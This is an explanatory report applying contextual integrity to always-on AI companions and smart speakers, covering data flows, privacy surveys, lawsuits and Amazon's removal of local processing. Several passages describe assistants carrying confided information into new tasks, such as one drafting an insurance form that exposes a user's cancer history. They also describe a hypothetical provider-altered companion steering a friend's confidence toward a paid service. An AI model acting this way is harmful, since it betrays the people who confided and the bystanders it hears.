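# Privacy norms for always-on AI companions whose values the provider can change

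## Always-on companions and the theory of contextual integrity

An always-on AI companion is an AI system that senses its user's surroundings for long periods, remembers what it learns, and converses as a personal confidant or helper. Current examples include wearables such as Omi and Amazon's Bee, which pair a small microphone with a phone app. The company that runs a companion can change its software remotely, and this can change what the companion favours, avoids and recommends. A user may therefore be confiding in a companion that will behave quite differently next month. People bring privacy norms to these conversations, which are social rules about who may learn what and under which conditions. They learned those norms from dealing with friends, doctors and colleagues, whose characters no company can change so quickly.

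Four parties have a stake in what the device hears. The user owns or wears the device and talks with it. A bystander is anyone else whose speech, image or affairs it captures, such as a friend at the table or an absent colleague the user talks about. The companion is the system that listens, stores and answers. The provider is the company that runs the companion and can change its software, whether or not it built the underlying AI model. The provider is invisible in ordinary use. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, describes products presented as one-to-one relationships, with a name, a consistent persona and a memory of past talks, even though a third party, the provider, can alter or end those relationships. Lange counts only the user, the AI and the provider, but constant listening also involves the bystander, who may never have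 heard of the product.

### From a spoken remark to a reply

Omi is a convenient example because it publishes its code and documents what happens to a conversation. The wearable picks up a remark and streams the audio to the user's phone over Bluetooth. According to Omi, the phone app then streams it to the company's servers, which decode it and send it to a speech-to-text provider, and the text appears in the app while people are still talking. Software separates the voices and compares each with a speech profile of the user. If the user names another speaker, Omi stores that person's voice to recognise it in later conversations.

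When nobody has spoken for a while, the server closes the conversation and processes it. It writes a title and an overview, picks out tasks and calendar events, and extracts short facts, which Omi calls memories and keeps linked to the conversation they came from. Memories can concern other people as well as the user. The help page *Conversations, Memories and chats*, by Hugo A., lists people, places, preferences and commitments among them. If a conversation has no useful content, the system marks it as discarded but does not delete it, though users can delete their data.

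The remark may come up again weeks later, when the user asks a question. According to Omi, a router sends questions that need context to a set of search tools, while a greeting gets a quick reply with no search of the memories. The model then writes its reply from whatever the tools return, with citations that link to the conversations it used.

The device only has to capture sound. Nearly all later processing can happen on the phone or on a server, and that choice determines who else receives the remark. Omi's phone app can transcribe audio on the phone or send it to a server that the user runs, but its standard setup uses the company's cloud. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, Echo speakers by default listen on the device for a wake word such as "Alexa" and send no audio to the cloud until they detect it or someone presses a button. A companion meant to follow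 the whole day cannot wait for a wake word. Amazon says its Bee companion instead processes conversations in real time without storing audio. But Bee keeps the transcripts, and BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* reports that it also tracks how the user is feeling and "shifts in your relationships".

### Where the provider can change the companion

A companion seems like one thing to the user but is made of several parts, sometimes from different companies. Lange points out that the provider could revise the interaction at each part separately. The right-hand column below is a judgement based on how the parts work.

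| Part | What it does | What a user could notice after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, learned in training, that turn input into a reply | A new model often differs in tone and ability straight away |
| Fine-tuning | Further training that pushes the weights towards chosen behaviour | A broad shift in manner; hardly a slight lean in its advice |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words | A new persona or a forbidden topic; rarely an instruction to favour a product |
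| Memory and retrieval | Selects which stored facts reach the model | Forgetting; seldom the use of an old fact for a new purpose |
| Filters | Block or replace certain inputs and replies | Refusals, which are plain to see |
| Routing | Sends each question to one of several models or tools | Uneven speed or quality, with no visible cause |

Users notice abrupt changes in a companion's manner. Lange cites updates to the companion app Replika in 2023 and to ChatGPT in 2025, after which people felt they had a different partner in the same conversation and could not reverse the change from within it. A change in what the companion recommends is much harder to notice, because the user never sees the answer the previous version would have given. Omi's citations help a little, since they show which conversations went into a reply, but they do not show why the model weighed them as it did. Omi's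 prompts and model choices are in a public code repository, where a determined user could follow changes to them. Few will, and published code does not by itself prove which version a server is running.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

The theory of contextual integrity can help determine whether any of this is a privacy problem, and for whom. Helen Nissenbaum set it out in a law review article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where, under older theories, there was little privacy to protect. Its central claim is that privacy means information flows according to the norms of the setting it comes from.

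*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five parameters for a norm of this kind: sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), information type and transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). In a mortgage example from *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015), a credit bureau (sender) passes a credit report (type) about an applicant (subject) to a bank (recipient), on condition that the applicant has signed a waiver (transmission principle). Other transmission principles include confidentiality, which forbids the recipient to pass the information on, and reciprocity, under which information flows both ways. If any one of the five parameters changes, a proper flow of information may become improper.

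Which values are appropriate depends on the setting. Nissenbaum (2007) observes in *Privacy in Context* that a personnel officer should not ask a candidate for a bank job about marital status, though the same question is acceptable on a date. A setting is a social domain, such as health care, education or home life, with its own roles and, above all, purposes. Nissenbaum (2015) rejects the idea that a technology or business model could be the setting, since a company could then write the norms that are supposed to bind it. When two friends talk near a companion, the norms of friendship therefore apply, regardless of the device's terms of service.

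An evaluator tests a new practice by first describing its information flows and comparing them with the established norm. Excerpts from Nissenbaum's 2010 book, collected by the university network consortium Internet2, divide the test into nine steps. Any departure from the norm in actors, information type or transmission principle counts as a prima facie violation, meaning a presumption against the practice that good reasons can overturn. The evaluator then considers who gains and who loses, general values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality shows why those purposes matter. Patients who expect their records to leak may lie to their doctors or stay away, so leaks damage health care as well as the patients. The same reasoning can count against the individual, as when doctors are allowed to report certain infectious diseases to the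 authorities because doing so serves health.

Nissenbaum (2007) concedes that this procedure favours existing custom, but replies that a breach of custom is a reason for suspicion and that investigation may end in embracing the change. Where no custom exists, *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) recommends deriving norms from the purposes of the activity. An always-on companion probably needs both methods, because it resembles a friend, a diary and a secretary but is not quite any of them.

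Contextual integrity differs from two more familiar ideas of privacy, secrecy and control. If privacy is secrecy, every disclosure reduces it, so telling a friend about an illness is a loss to weigh against the comfort received. On Nissenbaum's account, no privacy is lost provided the friend is a fit recipient and keeps the confidence. If privacy is control over information about oneself, consent is enough to make a disclosure acceptable. Nissenbaum treats consent as one transmission principle among many and doubts that it offers much protection by itself, because a notice detailed enough to be accurate is too long to read and a short one leaves out details that matter. The 2011 essay argues that consent to surgery works because training, licensing and professional codes support it. A companion app's consent screen has much less support of this kind, and only the user agrees to it, not bystanders.

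A critical law article, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, found no dissenters among the scientists who discuss the theory, but the theory is hard to apply, and identifying the five parameters of an information flow is only the start of an analysis. Nissenbaum's 2015 article acknowledges that explicit norms cover only a fraction of everyday flows, and cover informal gatherings least. Laws do not always match the norms people live by, and asking users for their preferences can miss the collective side of a norm, as *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) notes. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports a complaint by the researchers Shvartzshnaider and Duddu that much work on language models uses the theory as a checklist, detached from the practices of actual communities.

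### A remark over coffee

Suppose that Ruth tells her friend Daniel over coffee that she is in therapy. Daniel wears a companion that works roughly as Omi does.

| Parameter | Without a device | With the companion listening |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ruth | Ruth, and then Daniel's device |
| Recipient | Daniel, as her friend | Daniel, the provider and its speech-to-text supplier |
| Subject | Ruth | Ruth |
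| Information type | A passing remark about her life | Her recorded voice, a transcript, perhaps a stored fact: "Ruth is in therapy" |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, between friends who confide in each other | The provider's terms, which Daniel accepted; storage until he deletes it |

Ruth has said the same sentence in both cases, but only the subject, the person the information is about, is the same throughout. The device has become a sender. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, 2018) describes the same change in toasters that begin transmitting to the cloud. The recipients may also include people outside the companies. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone with the password to an Amazon Alexa account,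 such as a grandchild, can by default reach the saved recordings.

The change in information type is easy to underrate. Daniel would have half forgotten the remark by spring, but the companion can retrieve it word for word. Nissenbaum makes a similar comparison between a toll collector, who has at best a vague memory of passing cars, and an electronic tag that feeds a permanent central record. The transmission principle changes too, because friendship is Nissenbaum's example of reciprocity and Ruth learns nothing from the provider in return. Her protection now depends on Daniel, because Omi makes its users responsible for getting any consent the law requires from the people they record.

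This is a prima facie violation, and whether it stands depends on the purposes of the setting. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, a set of lecture slides (Nissenbaum, 2025), gives trust, autonomy and stability as the purposes of home and social life. Daniel gains a better memory and perhaps a reminder to ask Ruth how she is doing, which is a kindness. But Ruth carries most of the risk, and if friends come to expect recording, they will confide less, much as wary patients do. Nobody would have minded if Daniel had written the news in a diary, but a diary has no recipient except its owner. The comparison therefore supports a companion that transcribes and remembers entirely on Daniel's phone, and gives little support to one that sends Ruth's words to a company.

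Later use of information can raise a further problem even when the first flow was acceptable. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes an assistant that drafts a user's email to a colleague using something the user said while seeking health advice. The assistant held the information legitimately but then used it in a setting with different norms. The theory gives a clear answer in this case, at least, because the information reaches a new setting and possibly a new person.

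Suppose that Ruth notices the pendant, asks about it and says she does not mind. Some weeks later, the provider rewrites the system prompt so that the companion recommends a paid wellness service whenever someone seems to be under strain. Daniel asks how he can support Ruth, and the companion recommends the service. Her remark has not gone to a new company, and the written terms may be unchanged. Comparing the five parameters as they stood when she made the remark would show no change. Nissenbaum discussed a similar problem in 2019, when she wrote that she was increasingly persuaded the theory might need an additional parameter for use. She was thinking of takeovers, through which a company can acquire data that the rules would have stopped the other company from sending it. In Ruth's case, the owner stays the same and only the companion's behaviour changes. This raises the question of whether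 a flow that people have accepted remains appropriate when the provider later changes how the recipient behaves.

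## What users accept: surveys of home devices and chatbots

Whether an accepted information flow stays appropriate after a companion changes depends partly on what people originally accepted. Researchers have studied what people accept by asking large numbers of them to rate descriptions of information flows, first for household devices and later for chatbots.

### Home devices in 2018

Apthorpe and colleagues ran the founding survey of this kind. They listed values for four of Nissenbaum's five parameters: eight senders (including a door lock and a "personal assistant" such as the Amazon Echo), nine types of information, eight recipients, and twelve conditions such as "if its owner has given consent". The fifth parameter, the subject, was always the device's owner. They combined the lists and removed implausible results, such as a refrigerator reporting a heart rate, which left 3,840 information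 flows.

Each respondent rated about 80 flows that involved the same device and type of information and differed only in recipient and condition. Ratings ran from −2 (completely unacceptable) to +2 (completely acceptable). Two thousand Americans took part through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 1,731 passed an attention check. Collecting the answers took less than six hours and cost $2,800.

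The researchers then averaged the ratings of all flows that shared a recipient and a condition. Most averages were negative. With consent, however, the average was above zero for every recipient, ranging from 0.58 for intelligence agencies to 1.38 for immediate family. Notifying the owner helped much less (−0.82 to 0.40), and when a privacy policy permitted the flow, the average was still negative for nearly every recipient. Only use for advertising (−1.51 to −1.24) and indefinite storage (−1.53 to −0.87) made a flow less acceptable than no condition at all. The dislike of indefinite storage is a problem for companions, because their appeal depends largely on remembering.

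The recipient also affected the score. When information went to an internet provider, an intelligence agency or the owner's social media accounts instead of immediate family, the score changed significantly in at least 98% of comparisons. When it went to another device in the home, the score changed significantly in only 12%. Apthorpe and colleagues suggest that people may hold a broader norm that separates recipients inside the home from those outside it. The device and the type of information made less difference, with average scores between −0.87 and −0.23.

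The respondents were younger and better educated than Americans in general. A more serious gap is that the survey covered only owners, although the device listens to everyone. The results therefore do not show what Ruth would accept when her friend's companion hears about her therapy. The researchers mention guests and roommates as subjects for later work.

### Chatbot conversations in 2025

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, put similar questions to 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Each read 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, its country, the purpose, which conversations it received, whether the user had been asked or told, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether identifying details had been removed. Respondents rated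 from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the use was appropriate and, separately, how far they agreed that it would concern them.

A statistical model estimated how much each detail changed the ratings, allowing for some people rating everything higher than others do. In the baseline scenario, which was close to a best case, a hospital in the United States receives all the conversations in order to improve people's experience with AI. It has asked for consent in advance, and the conversations are anonymous and free of identifying details. This scenario scored only 41.4 for appropriateness, where 50 is neutral, and 62.4 for concern. The table gives the shift in points when one detail changes, with standard errors in brackets.

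| Change from the starting scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not informed, instead of asked in advance | −4.15 (0.76) | +2.42 (0.73) |
| User informed, instead of asked in advance | −0.37 (0.71) | +0.23 (0.71) |
| Identifying details left in | −2.03 (0.59) | +2.33 (0.58) |
| Conversations not anonymous | −1.36 (0.58) | +1.12 (0.58) |
| Big tech company instead of hospital | +1.28 (1.07) | +0.18 (1.12) |
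| Personalised advertising instead of improving AI | −0.71 (1.17) | +0.08 (1.17) |
| Health conversations only, instead of all | −0.44 (0.86) | +1.26 (0.89) |

Tran and colleagues conclude that safeguards matter to people and that recipient, purpose, content and country have no detectable effect. The figures support a weaker conclusion. Removing all three safeguards lowers appropriateness by about 7.5 points in total, from a level already below neutral. The estimated effect of anonymity is barely larger than that of having a big tech company as the recipient. It reached significance mainly because it was estimated more precisely, since half the scenarios were anonymous and only about one in seven named any given recipient. The study could have missed a real difference of two or three points between recipients.

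The paper's results table also contains errors. The p-value for anonymity is printed as below .001, although its t-value implies about .02, and the appropriateness figures for China and the European Union duplicate two rows about recipients. The effect of not informing users is large enough to hold despite these errors. But ratings were almost the same whether users were only notified of the collection or asked for consent first, whereas in 2018 consent was rated clearly higher than notification. The newer respondents seem to have objected mainly to not being told.

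In the same survey, 82% of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that these would stay private (40 out of 100). Yet 47% had used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice, 35% for personal finances and 27% for mental health support. Contextual integrity partly explains this, since people also tell doctors sensitive things. The doubt is harder to explain, since few patients would confide in a doctor they expected to tell others.

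Respondents would let a chatbot use their chat history to give more personal answers (62.9), but not their email (16.6) or the contents of their device (21.4). Offering a subscription worth $200 a month barely changed these figures. Tran and colleagues did not ask about a microphone that stays on all day, but people who refuse a chatbot access to their email seem unlikely to be more willing to let it listen to their conversations at home.

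### Why the recipient seemed to stop mattering

The recipient is one of the parameters of contextual integrity, so the theory would have a serious problem if people really did not care who receives their conversations. Their apparent indifference has several less drastic explanations.

The most likely explanation is that the two surveys offered different recipients. The 2018 comparison was between outsiders and the owner's family. In the 2025 survey, every recipient was an outsider, such as a hospital, an insurer, a government agency or a charity. The outsiders in the 2018 survey also scored fairly close together. With consent, intelligence agencies scored 0.58, internet providers 0.83 and social media accounts 0.84, on a scale four points wide. Both sets of results would fit a population that distinguishes sharply between its own circle and outsiders, but only slightly among outsiders.

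Study design probably contributed. Apthorpe and colleagues showed recipients side by side in a grid, which invites comparison. Tran and colleagues changed seven details at once in a paragraph, and the three safeguards came last, where they may have been easiest to remember. Combining details at random also produced strange cases, such as a hospital that wants the conversations to fight terrorism. The theory predicts that a recipient's appropriateness depends on the purpose, so people might find a hospital acceptable when it assesses mental health but not when it personalises advertising. An average over all purposes would hide this difference. Tran and colleagues tested whether privacy attitudes interacted with consent and country, but not whether recipient interacted with purpose, and they acknowledge that their method cannot isolate more complex flows.

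The data differed as well. A thermostat reading belongs to one recognisable setting, but a chat history can mix work, illness and quarrels, so no single recipient is obviously right for all of it. This difference cannot fully explain the change in results, because limiting the scenario to health conversations had no detectable effect. Tran and colleagues favour general distrust as the explanation, and their respondents did tend to distrust websites (43.8). But respondents in 2018 had also rejected most flows, so distrust alone does not explain why the results changed.

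There is direct evidence that users still care who receives their data when the options differ sharply. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60% of respondents would prefer an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images. Neither of the two larger surveys compared an AI tool that keeps data private with one that sends it to a company.

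### The companion and the company behind it

The interviews in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* suggest why the contrast is so strong. The study asked 12 disabled adults in the United States what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT about their disability. Six found it easier to tell the assistant than to tell people, because it needs the facts and does not judge. One of the six contrasted it with ride-hailing drivers who had cancelled on learning that the passenger was blind. Three others thought mainly of the company that stores the conversation, and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. The paper concludes that both groups applied ordinary norms, but to different recipients. One participant, who fits neither group, avoided giving the assistant a fuller picture because it might pass judgement. It had already answered this participant's question about suitable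 jobs with advice to handle feedback better.

Participants had detailed norms for the assistant and could explain which task justified which disclosure, and in what words. Many stated a need without giving the diagnosis, for instance by asking for answers that suit a screen reader. They had fewer and more general expectations of the company: it should not link the information to their identity, should use it for limited purposes and should not keep it too long. The researchers attribute this difference to people's daily contact with the assistant, since they have no comparable relationship with the company. An always-on companion would weaken the detailed norms too, because a user who leaves out a diagnosis may still reveal it when the microphone picks up a phone call with the clinic.

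Users of romantic companions similarly distinguish between the companion and the platform, though both receive the same conversation. The 17 people interviewed for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) generally saw AI partners as less risky than human ones, and their boundaries, which the AI partners helped shape, loosened as trust grew. They still worried about surveillance by the platform, and some protected their real-world identities.

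*Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) explains how fluent conversation can lead people to treat a system socially and disclose more as they feel a growing rapport, while the company that may read what they say is not visible to them. Companies have a commercial reason to encourage attachment, since it increases use. The paper, by philosophers mostly at Oxford, also notes that if an AI system does not itself understand or experience what it receives, and nobody else can access the data, a person could have something like therapy without anyone learning their secrets. Users who feel safe with a machine that cannot judge them are therefore partly right, but only if the provider cannot access the data. The paper's predictions are tentative because some studies find that people feel discomfort with AI systems and so disclose less.

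Some users of AI companions have detailed norms for the provider as well as for the companion. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) analysed 2,909 Reddit posts from communities devoted to such products. Some users described their chats as like a diary, and one compared stored memories to being under surveillance at home while talking with friends. Another wanted to know exactly which conversations developers and support staff could read, what would happen in a breach, and what would protect users who later became employees. Another refused to link an email account because "a companion doesn't need access to everything" in it. The study found these posts by searching for words such as "privacy" and "delete data", so its sample favours people who had already thought about privacy.

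People may just need an occasion to think about the company. Cuadra and colleagues worked with five older adults who were learning to use smart speakers. At first the participants expressed little worry and did not know who could access their data. They raised more nuanced concerns when the researchers showed them cards describing specific information flows, based partly on each person's own use. A study of five people is weak evidence, but the result fits the Reddit posts, where a changed policy or a demand for identity documents often led users to think about the company. It also suggests that a provider should not treat users' silence about the company as approval.

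### How memory moves a disclosure

Memory features routinely carry what a user discloses in one setting into another, as when the health remark resurfaced in an email to a colleague. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* describes this as a change in transmission principle, from use in one task to use in every task.

Users often do not choose what a chatbot stores in its memory. The same paper cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, in which the system had created 96% of the entries without the user asking. The entries included health information for 35% of the users.

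Seven of the 12 interviewees welcomed memory because it spared them from explaining their disability again. This makes the assistant more accessible to people who type slowly. But stored facts also came up where participants didn't want them. After one participant mentioned morning caregivers, every suggestion to drink water came with a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap. Another participant researched something for a client, and the assistant stored the client's details as the participant's own. The assistant also objected to a dinner plan with a friend because of a diet that belonged to a separate persona.

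These cases are mostly irritating. *Beyond Disclosure* gives a more harmful, hypothetical example, in which a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell an insurer about the past diagnosis. The survivor talks to a chatbot about fear of the cancer returning, and later asks it to help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft doesn't mention cancer, but it includes regular hospital check-ups and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software then rates the survivor as a higher risk. Each step was lawful and the insurer never saw the chat, but what the survivor confided still caused harm. Nothing in the example requires unusual technology.

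Four of the eight interviewees who discussed a control for marking each remark as one to remember or forget declined it, and one pointed out that nobody can specify in advance when a fact will be relevant. Two participants judged a resurfaced fact by whether it was relevant to the current task. One of them also wanted the assistant to say when it was using something from an earlier conversation, and why. Both checks apply when a fact is used, so they could also catch a companion using an old confidence for a new purpose, but only if the companion applied them honestly, which the provider controls.

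### Habit, resignation and legitimate norms

A sceptic may doubt that these surveys reveal norms worth respecting, since people get used to what companies do. In 2018, owners of smart devices rated most information flows slightly more acceptable than non-owners did, and Apthorpe and colleagues speculate that familiarity explains why fitness trackers scored higher than smart door locks. If exposure leads to acceptance, a provider could create its own norm by selling enough companions.

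People also give up on protecting their privacy. Register and colleagues review research on "privacy fatigue", in which people grow tired of managing complicated data flows and disclose more. One Reddit user in the study by Azam and colleagues had handed over identity documents well over a dozen times and saw little harm in doing so again. A blind interviewee in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* could be cautious because they had help from a sighted spouse and a paid interpreting service, and recognised that others without such help might decide to sacrifice their privacy.

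Under contextual integrity, a practice must serve the purposes of its setting, even if users accept it. If users of a companion became resigned to advertisers reading their confessions, the practice would still fail this test because it would damage confiding.

The reply is sound, but it relies less on measured opinion and more on a judgement about what friendship or home life is for, which surveys cannot settle. The objection also explains people's behaviour better than their ratings. Resigned people should call bad practices acceptable, but the average appropriateness score in 2025 was 37.6 out of 100. Respondents kept using ChatGPT without coming to approve of what might happen to their conversations. The ratings are therefore better evidence of what users accept than heavy use is, even if a provider cites that use as proof of consent.

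### What the surveys did not ask

Neither large survey included a question about value changes, in which the provider changes what a companion favours, avoids or recommends without any action by the user. The nearest condition in 2018 was the use of information to develop new features for a device, which did not score above neutral for any recipient outside the home. In 2025 the nearest purposes were training future AI models and improving people's experience with AI, and their ratings hardly differed. All three concern how a company uses data, not how a companion's behaviour might change towards someone who has already confided in it.

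In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues examined 111 Reddit posts, with their comments, about the companion app Replika. Users shared intimate details freely and seldom discussed privacy as such, but they grew more distrustful of the company when updates noticeably altered their companions. One user had become hesitant to raise intimate topics because new guidelines might arrive at any time and leave the user feeling judged. The prospect of a value change was discouraging this user from disclosing, even though no one new would receive the information. A single user from a self-selected forum cannot show how common this feeling is.

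The survey method could test this with few changes. Researchers would keep all five parameters fixed and vary only what happens to the companion afterwards. In one version of Ruth's story, Daniel's companion would stay the same. In another, the provider would make it promote a paid wellness service to people under strain, and in a third, the provider would tell Daniel before doing so. If the ratings differed, people would be objecting to the value change itself. The survey would need to ask about Ruth's side as well as Daniel's, because a notice to Daniel doesn't help her unless he passes it on.

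## Amazon Echo: from wake words to compulsory cloud processing

The Amazon Echo, a smart speaker on sale since 2014, is an example of a device that its provider changed after people had brought it into their homes. In March 2025 Amazon removed a setting from speakers it had already sold that had kept recordings of users' voices on the device. The setting had been a second limit on what Amazon could hear, in addition to the wake word, which an Echo normally waits for before it sends any audio.

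### The wake word as a technical boundary

An Echo's microphones stay on while a small program on the device checks the sound for the wake word. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) studied this program by taking control of a first-generation Echo and decrypting its traffic with Amazon's servers. The program scores the certainty of a match from 0 to 1. Above 0.57, the Echo turns on its light and starts sending audio. During music or a call the threshold drops to 0.43, presumably because noise makes a real wake word harder to recognise. A score between 0.1 and the threshold counts as a near miss, and no audio leaves the device.

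In 2017 Amazon added a second check, in which a more powerful recogniser in the cloud examines the same audio and stops the stream if it finds no wake word. But the cloud can only check audio it has already received, so some speech leaves the home even when this check catches a false activation.

| Check on the device | Check in the cloud | Audio that leaves the home |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the sound | Does not take place | None |
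| Accepts it by mistake | Rejects it | At least 1 to 2 seconds, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word |
| Accepts it by mistake | Accepts it by mistake | Easily 10 seconds or more |

Two seconds may contain a name. Ten seconds is long enough for Ruth to tell Daniel that she is in therapy.

The Echo sent audio only while its light was on, so owners could rely on the light. Traffic from the other speakers in the study fitted the same pattern, except that Xiaomi's speaker seemed to upload audio with its light off when a sound nearly triggered it.

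In contextual integrity terms, the wake word is a transmission principle under which speech may pass to Amazon on condition that someone has addressed the device. Software enforces this condition, which makes it stronger than a promise in a privacy policy, but Amazon can update the software. Schönherr and colleagues found that the company already changed part of the listening system about once a week. The Echo stored 50 audio "fingerprints", mostly of Amazon's current commercials, so that the word "Alexa" in an advert would not wake it. It also reported matches to Amazon, which the researchers warned could help build a profile of what a household watches.

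### How often the wake word failed

The same team tested 11 speakers from 8 makers in a soundproof room. They played television series, news and recorded speech from about a metre away, and light sensors logged each time a speaker woke. Each 24-hour sample ran twice. The researchers then replayed every suspected mistake ten times and discarded cases where someone had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander". The table gives the results for the speakers with English wake words. The last column covers recordings of real dinner parties in homes, which the total also includes.

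| Wake word | Accidental triggers in 13 days of audio | Of these, in 24 hours of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana or Hey Cortana (Microsoft) | 198 | 1 |
| Alexa (Amazon) | 100 | 1 |
| Computer (Amazon) | 80 | 3 |
| Amazon (Amazon) | 67 | 10 |
| Echo (Amazon) | 43 | 0 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | 7 |
| Hey Siri (Apple) | 9 | 1 |

Television series accidentally triggered "Alexa" 31 times in 120 hours, or about once every four hours. The researchers played everything twice, so a single viewing would probably produce somewhat fewer triggers. The dinner parties are closer to what a smart speaker picks up in a home with the television off, and they triggered "Alexa" only once in a day of audio. Schönherr and colleagues note that the dinner recordings contain fewer words, though this did not reduce accidental triggers for the wake word "Amazon".

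Most false activations came from phrases that sound like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" or "a city" for "Hey Siri". About three quarters of the accidental triggers for the Amazon and Google speakers worked at least four times in ten, so a phrase that a family uses often could wake its speaker repeatedly. For many wake words, the cloud check missed about half of the false activations, but Microsoft's missed only 8 of 197.

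These counts describe software from 2019 and 2020, and later updates to either recogniser could have raised or lowered them. They are still evidence that a wake word reduces unwanted recording without preventing it.

### Reviewers, advertisers and children's recordings

In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that Amazon employees were listening to what people told Alexa, and reports about Google and Apple followed that summer. Employees and contractors were transcribing and labelling recordings to improve speech recognition. After an uproar, many companies paused this work, and Amazon let users opt out of human review. The companies had held the recordings all along, but people objected to human recipients because they had thought they were speaking to a machine.

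Amazon still has people review what it says is "an extremely small sample" of Alexa interactions, for example to check whether Alexa misheard Austin as Boston. Reviewers may also judge whether an answer was appropriate and properly personalised, which gives them some influence over how Alexa treats its users. Users can control whether Amazon uses their voice recordings for this review, and they can delete the recordings, but Amazon may keep using systems it has already trained on them.

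Amazon has also used what people say to Alexa for advertising. Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, has studied how the company infers interests from Echo use and targets adverts accordingly. The university's news site gives the example of someone who asks Alexa for a Rolling Stones song and later sees an advert for posters of the band. The deliberate request is enough for this, without any secret eavesdropping. Amazon is still the recipient, but a request for music is now used to advertise posters. Nissenbaum considered adding a parameter for use to cover this kind of case.

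In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that Amazon had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default and had failed to delete all transcripts when parents asked. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle.

### False wakes in court

Private lawsuits have dealt with whether people agreed to accidental recordings. The plaintiffs in *Garner v. Amazon*, a federal case in Washington State, include people who registered an Alexa device and people who only lived with one. They argued that Amazon had failed to disclose false wakes and had kept recordings indefinitely, according to *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

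The registered users lost on this point in March 2026. The judge found that Amazon had told them about false wakes at registration, and had acknowledged that these may be more frequent if someone in the household "happens to be named Alexa or to drive a Lexus". Top Class Actions (2026) reports that the judge thought Amazon's deletion promises could mislead people if the company kept transcripts, but saw no evidence from which a reasonable jury could find that the plaintiffs were harmed. Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* reports that the plaintiffs asked the judge to reinstate the claim, and that Amazon opposed the request in May.

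Some people who had not registered a device had more success in court. MLex's *Amazon fails to fully avoid US wiretapping case over Alexa recordings* (2026) explains that the judge allowed wiretapping claims over accidental wakes but not over deliberate commands, because Amazon is a party to the conversation when a household member deliberately speaks to Alexa. Contextual integrity supports the same distinction, since a person who asks Alexa for the weather has chosen Amazon as the recipient, unlike someone who accidentally wakes the device by saying "a lesson" to a friend.

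However, the judge had already refused to let the unregistered people sue as a group. MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) reports that they had offered no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person. Few people will go to court alone over several seconds of audio, so in practice bystanders are less able than users to pursue a claim, even though theirs is better.

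A second case concerns voice ID, which Alexa uses to tell household members apart. Illinois law requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a voiceprint, with damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless one. *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025) reports that a federal judge has certified a class of people in Illinois whose voiceprints Amazon created, and that the parties scheduled a second mediation for 29 October 2026. Amazon denies the allegations. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025) puts the class at 1.2 million people, so damages for just one negligent violation per person would total $1.2 billion. Settlements are usually far smaller. Google's $68 million settlement over Google Assistant will pay 1.49 million claimants between $2 and $56 each, according to *Google's $68m Assistant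 privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026).

### The end of local processing in March 2025

Until 2025, some Echo owners could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker convert speech to text itself instead of sending Amazon the audio. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that the setting worked on only three models (the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15) and only in the United States with the device set to English. TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices* explains that the speaker still sent Amazon a written transcript of each command.

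On 14 March 2025 Amazon told owners by email that the setting would end on 28 March. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* notes that the email apparently went only to people who had the setting switched on. In the email, quoted in BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, Amazon explained that it was adding generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". Amazon would automatically switch anyone who did nothing to another setting, "Don't save recordings".

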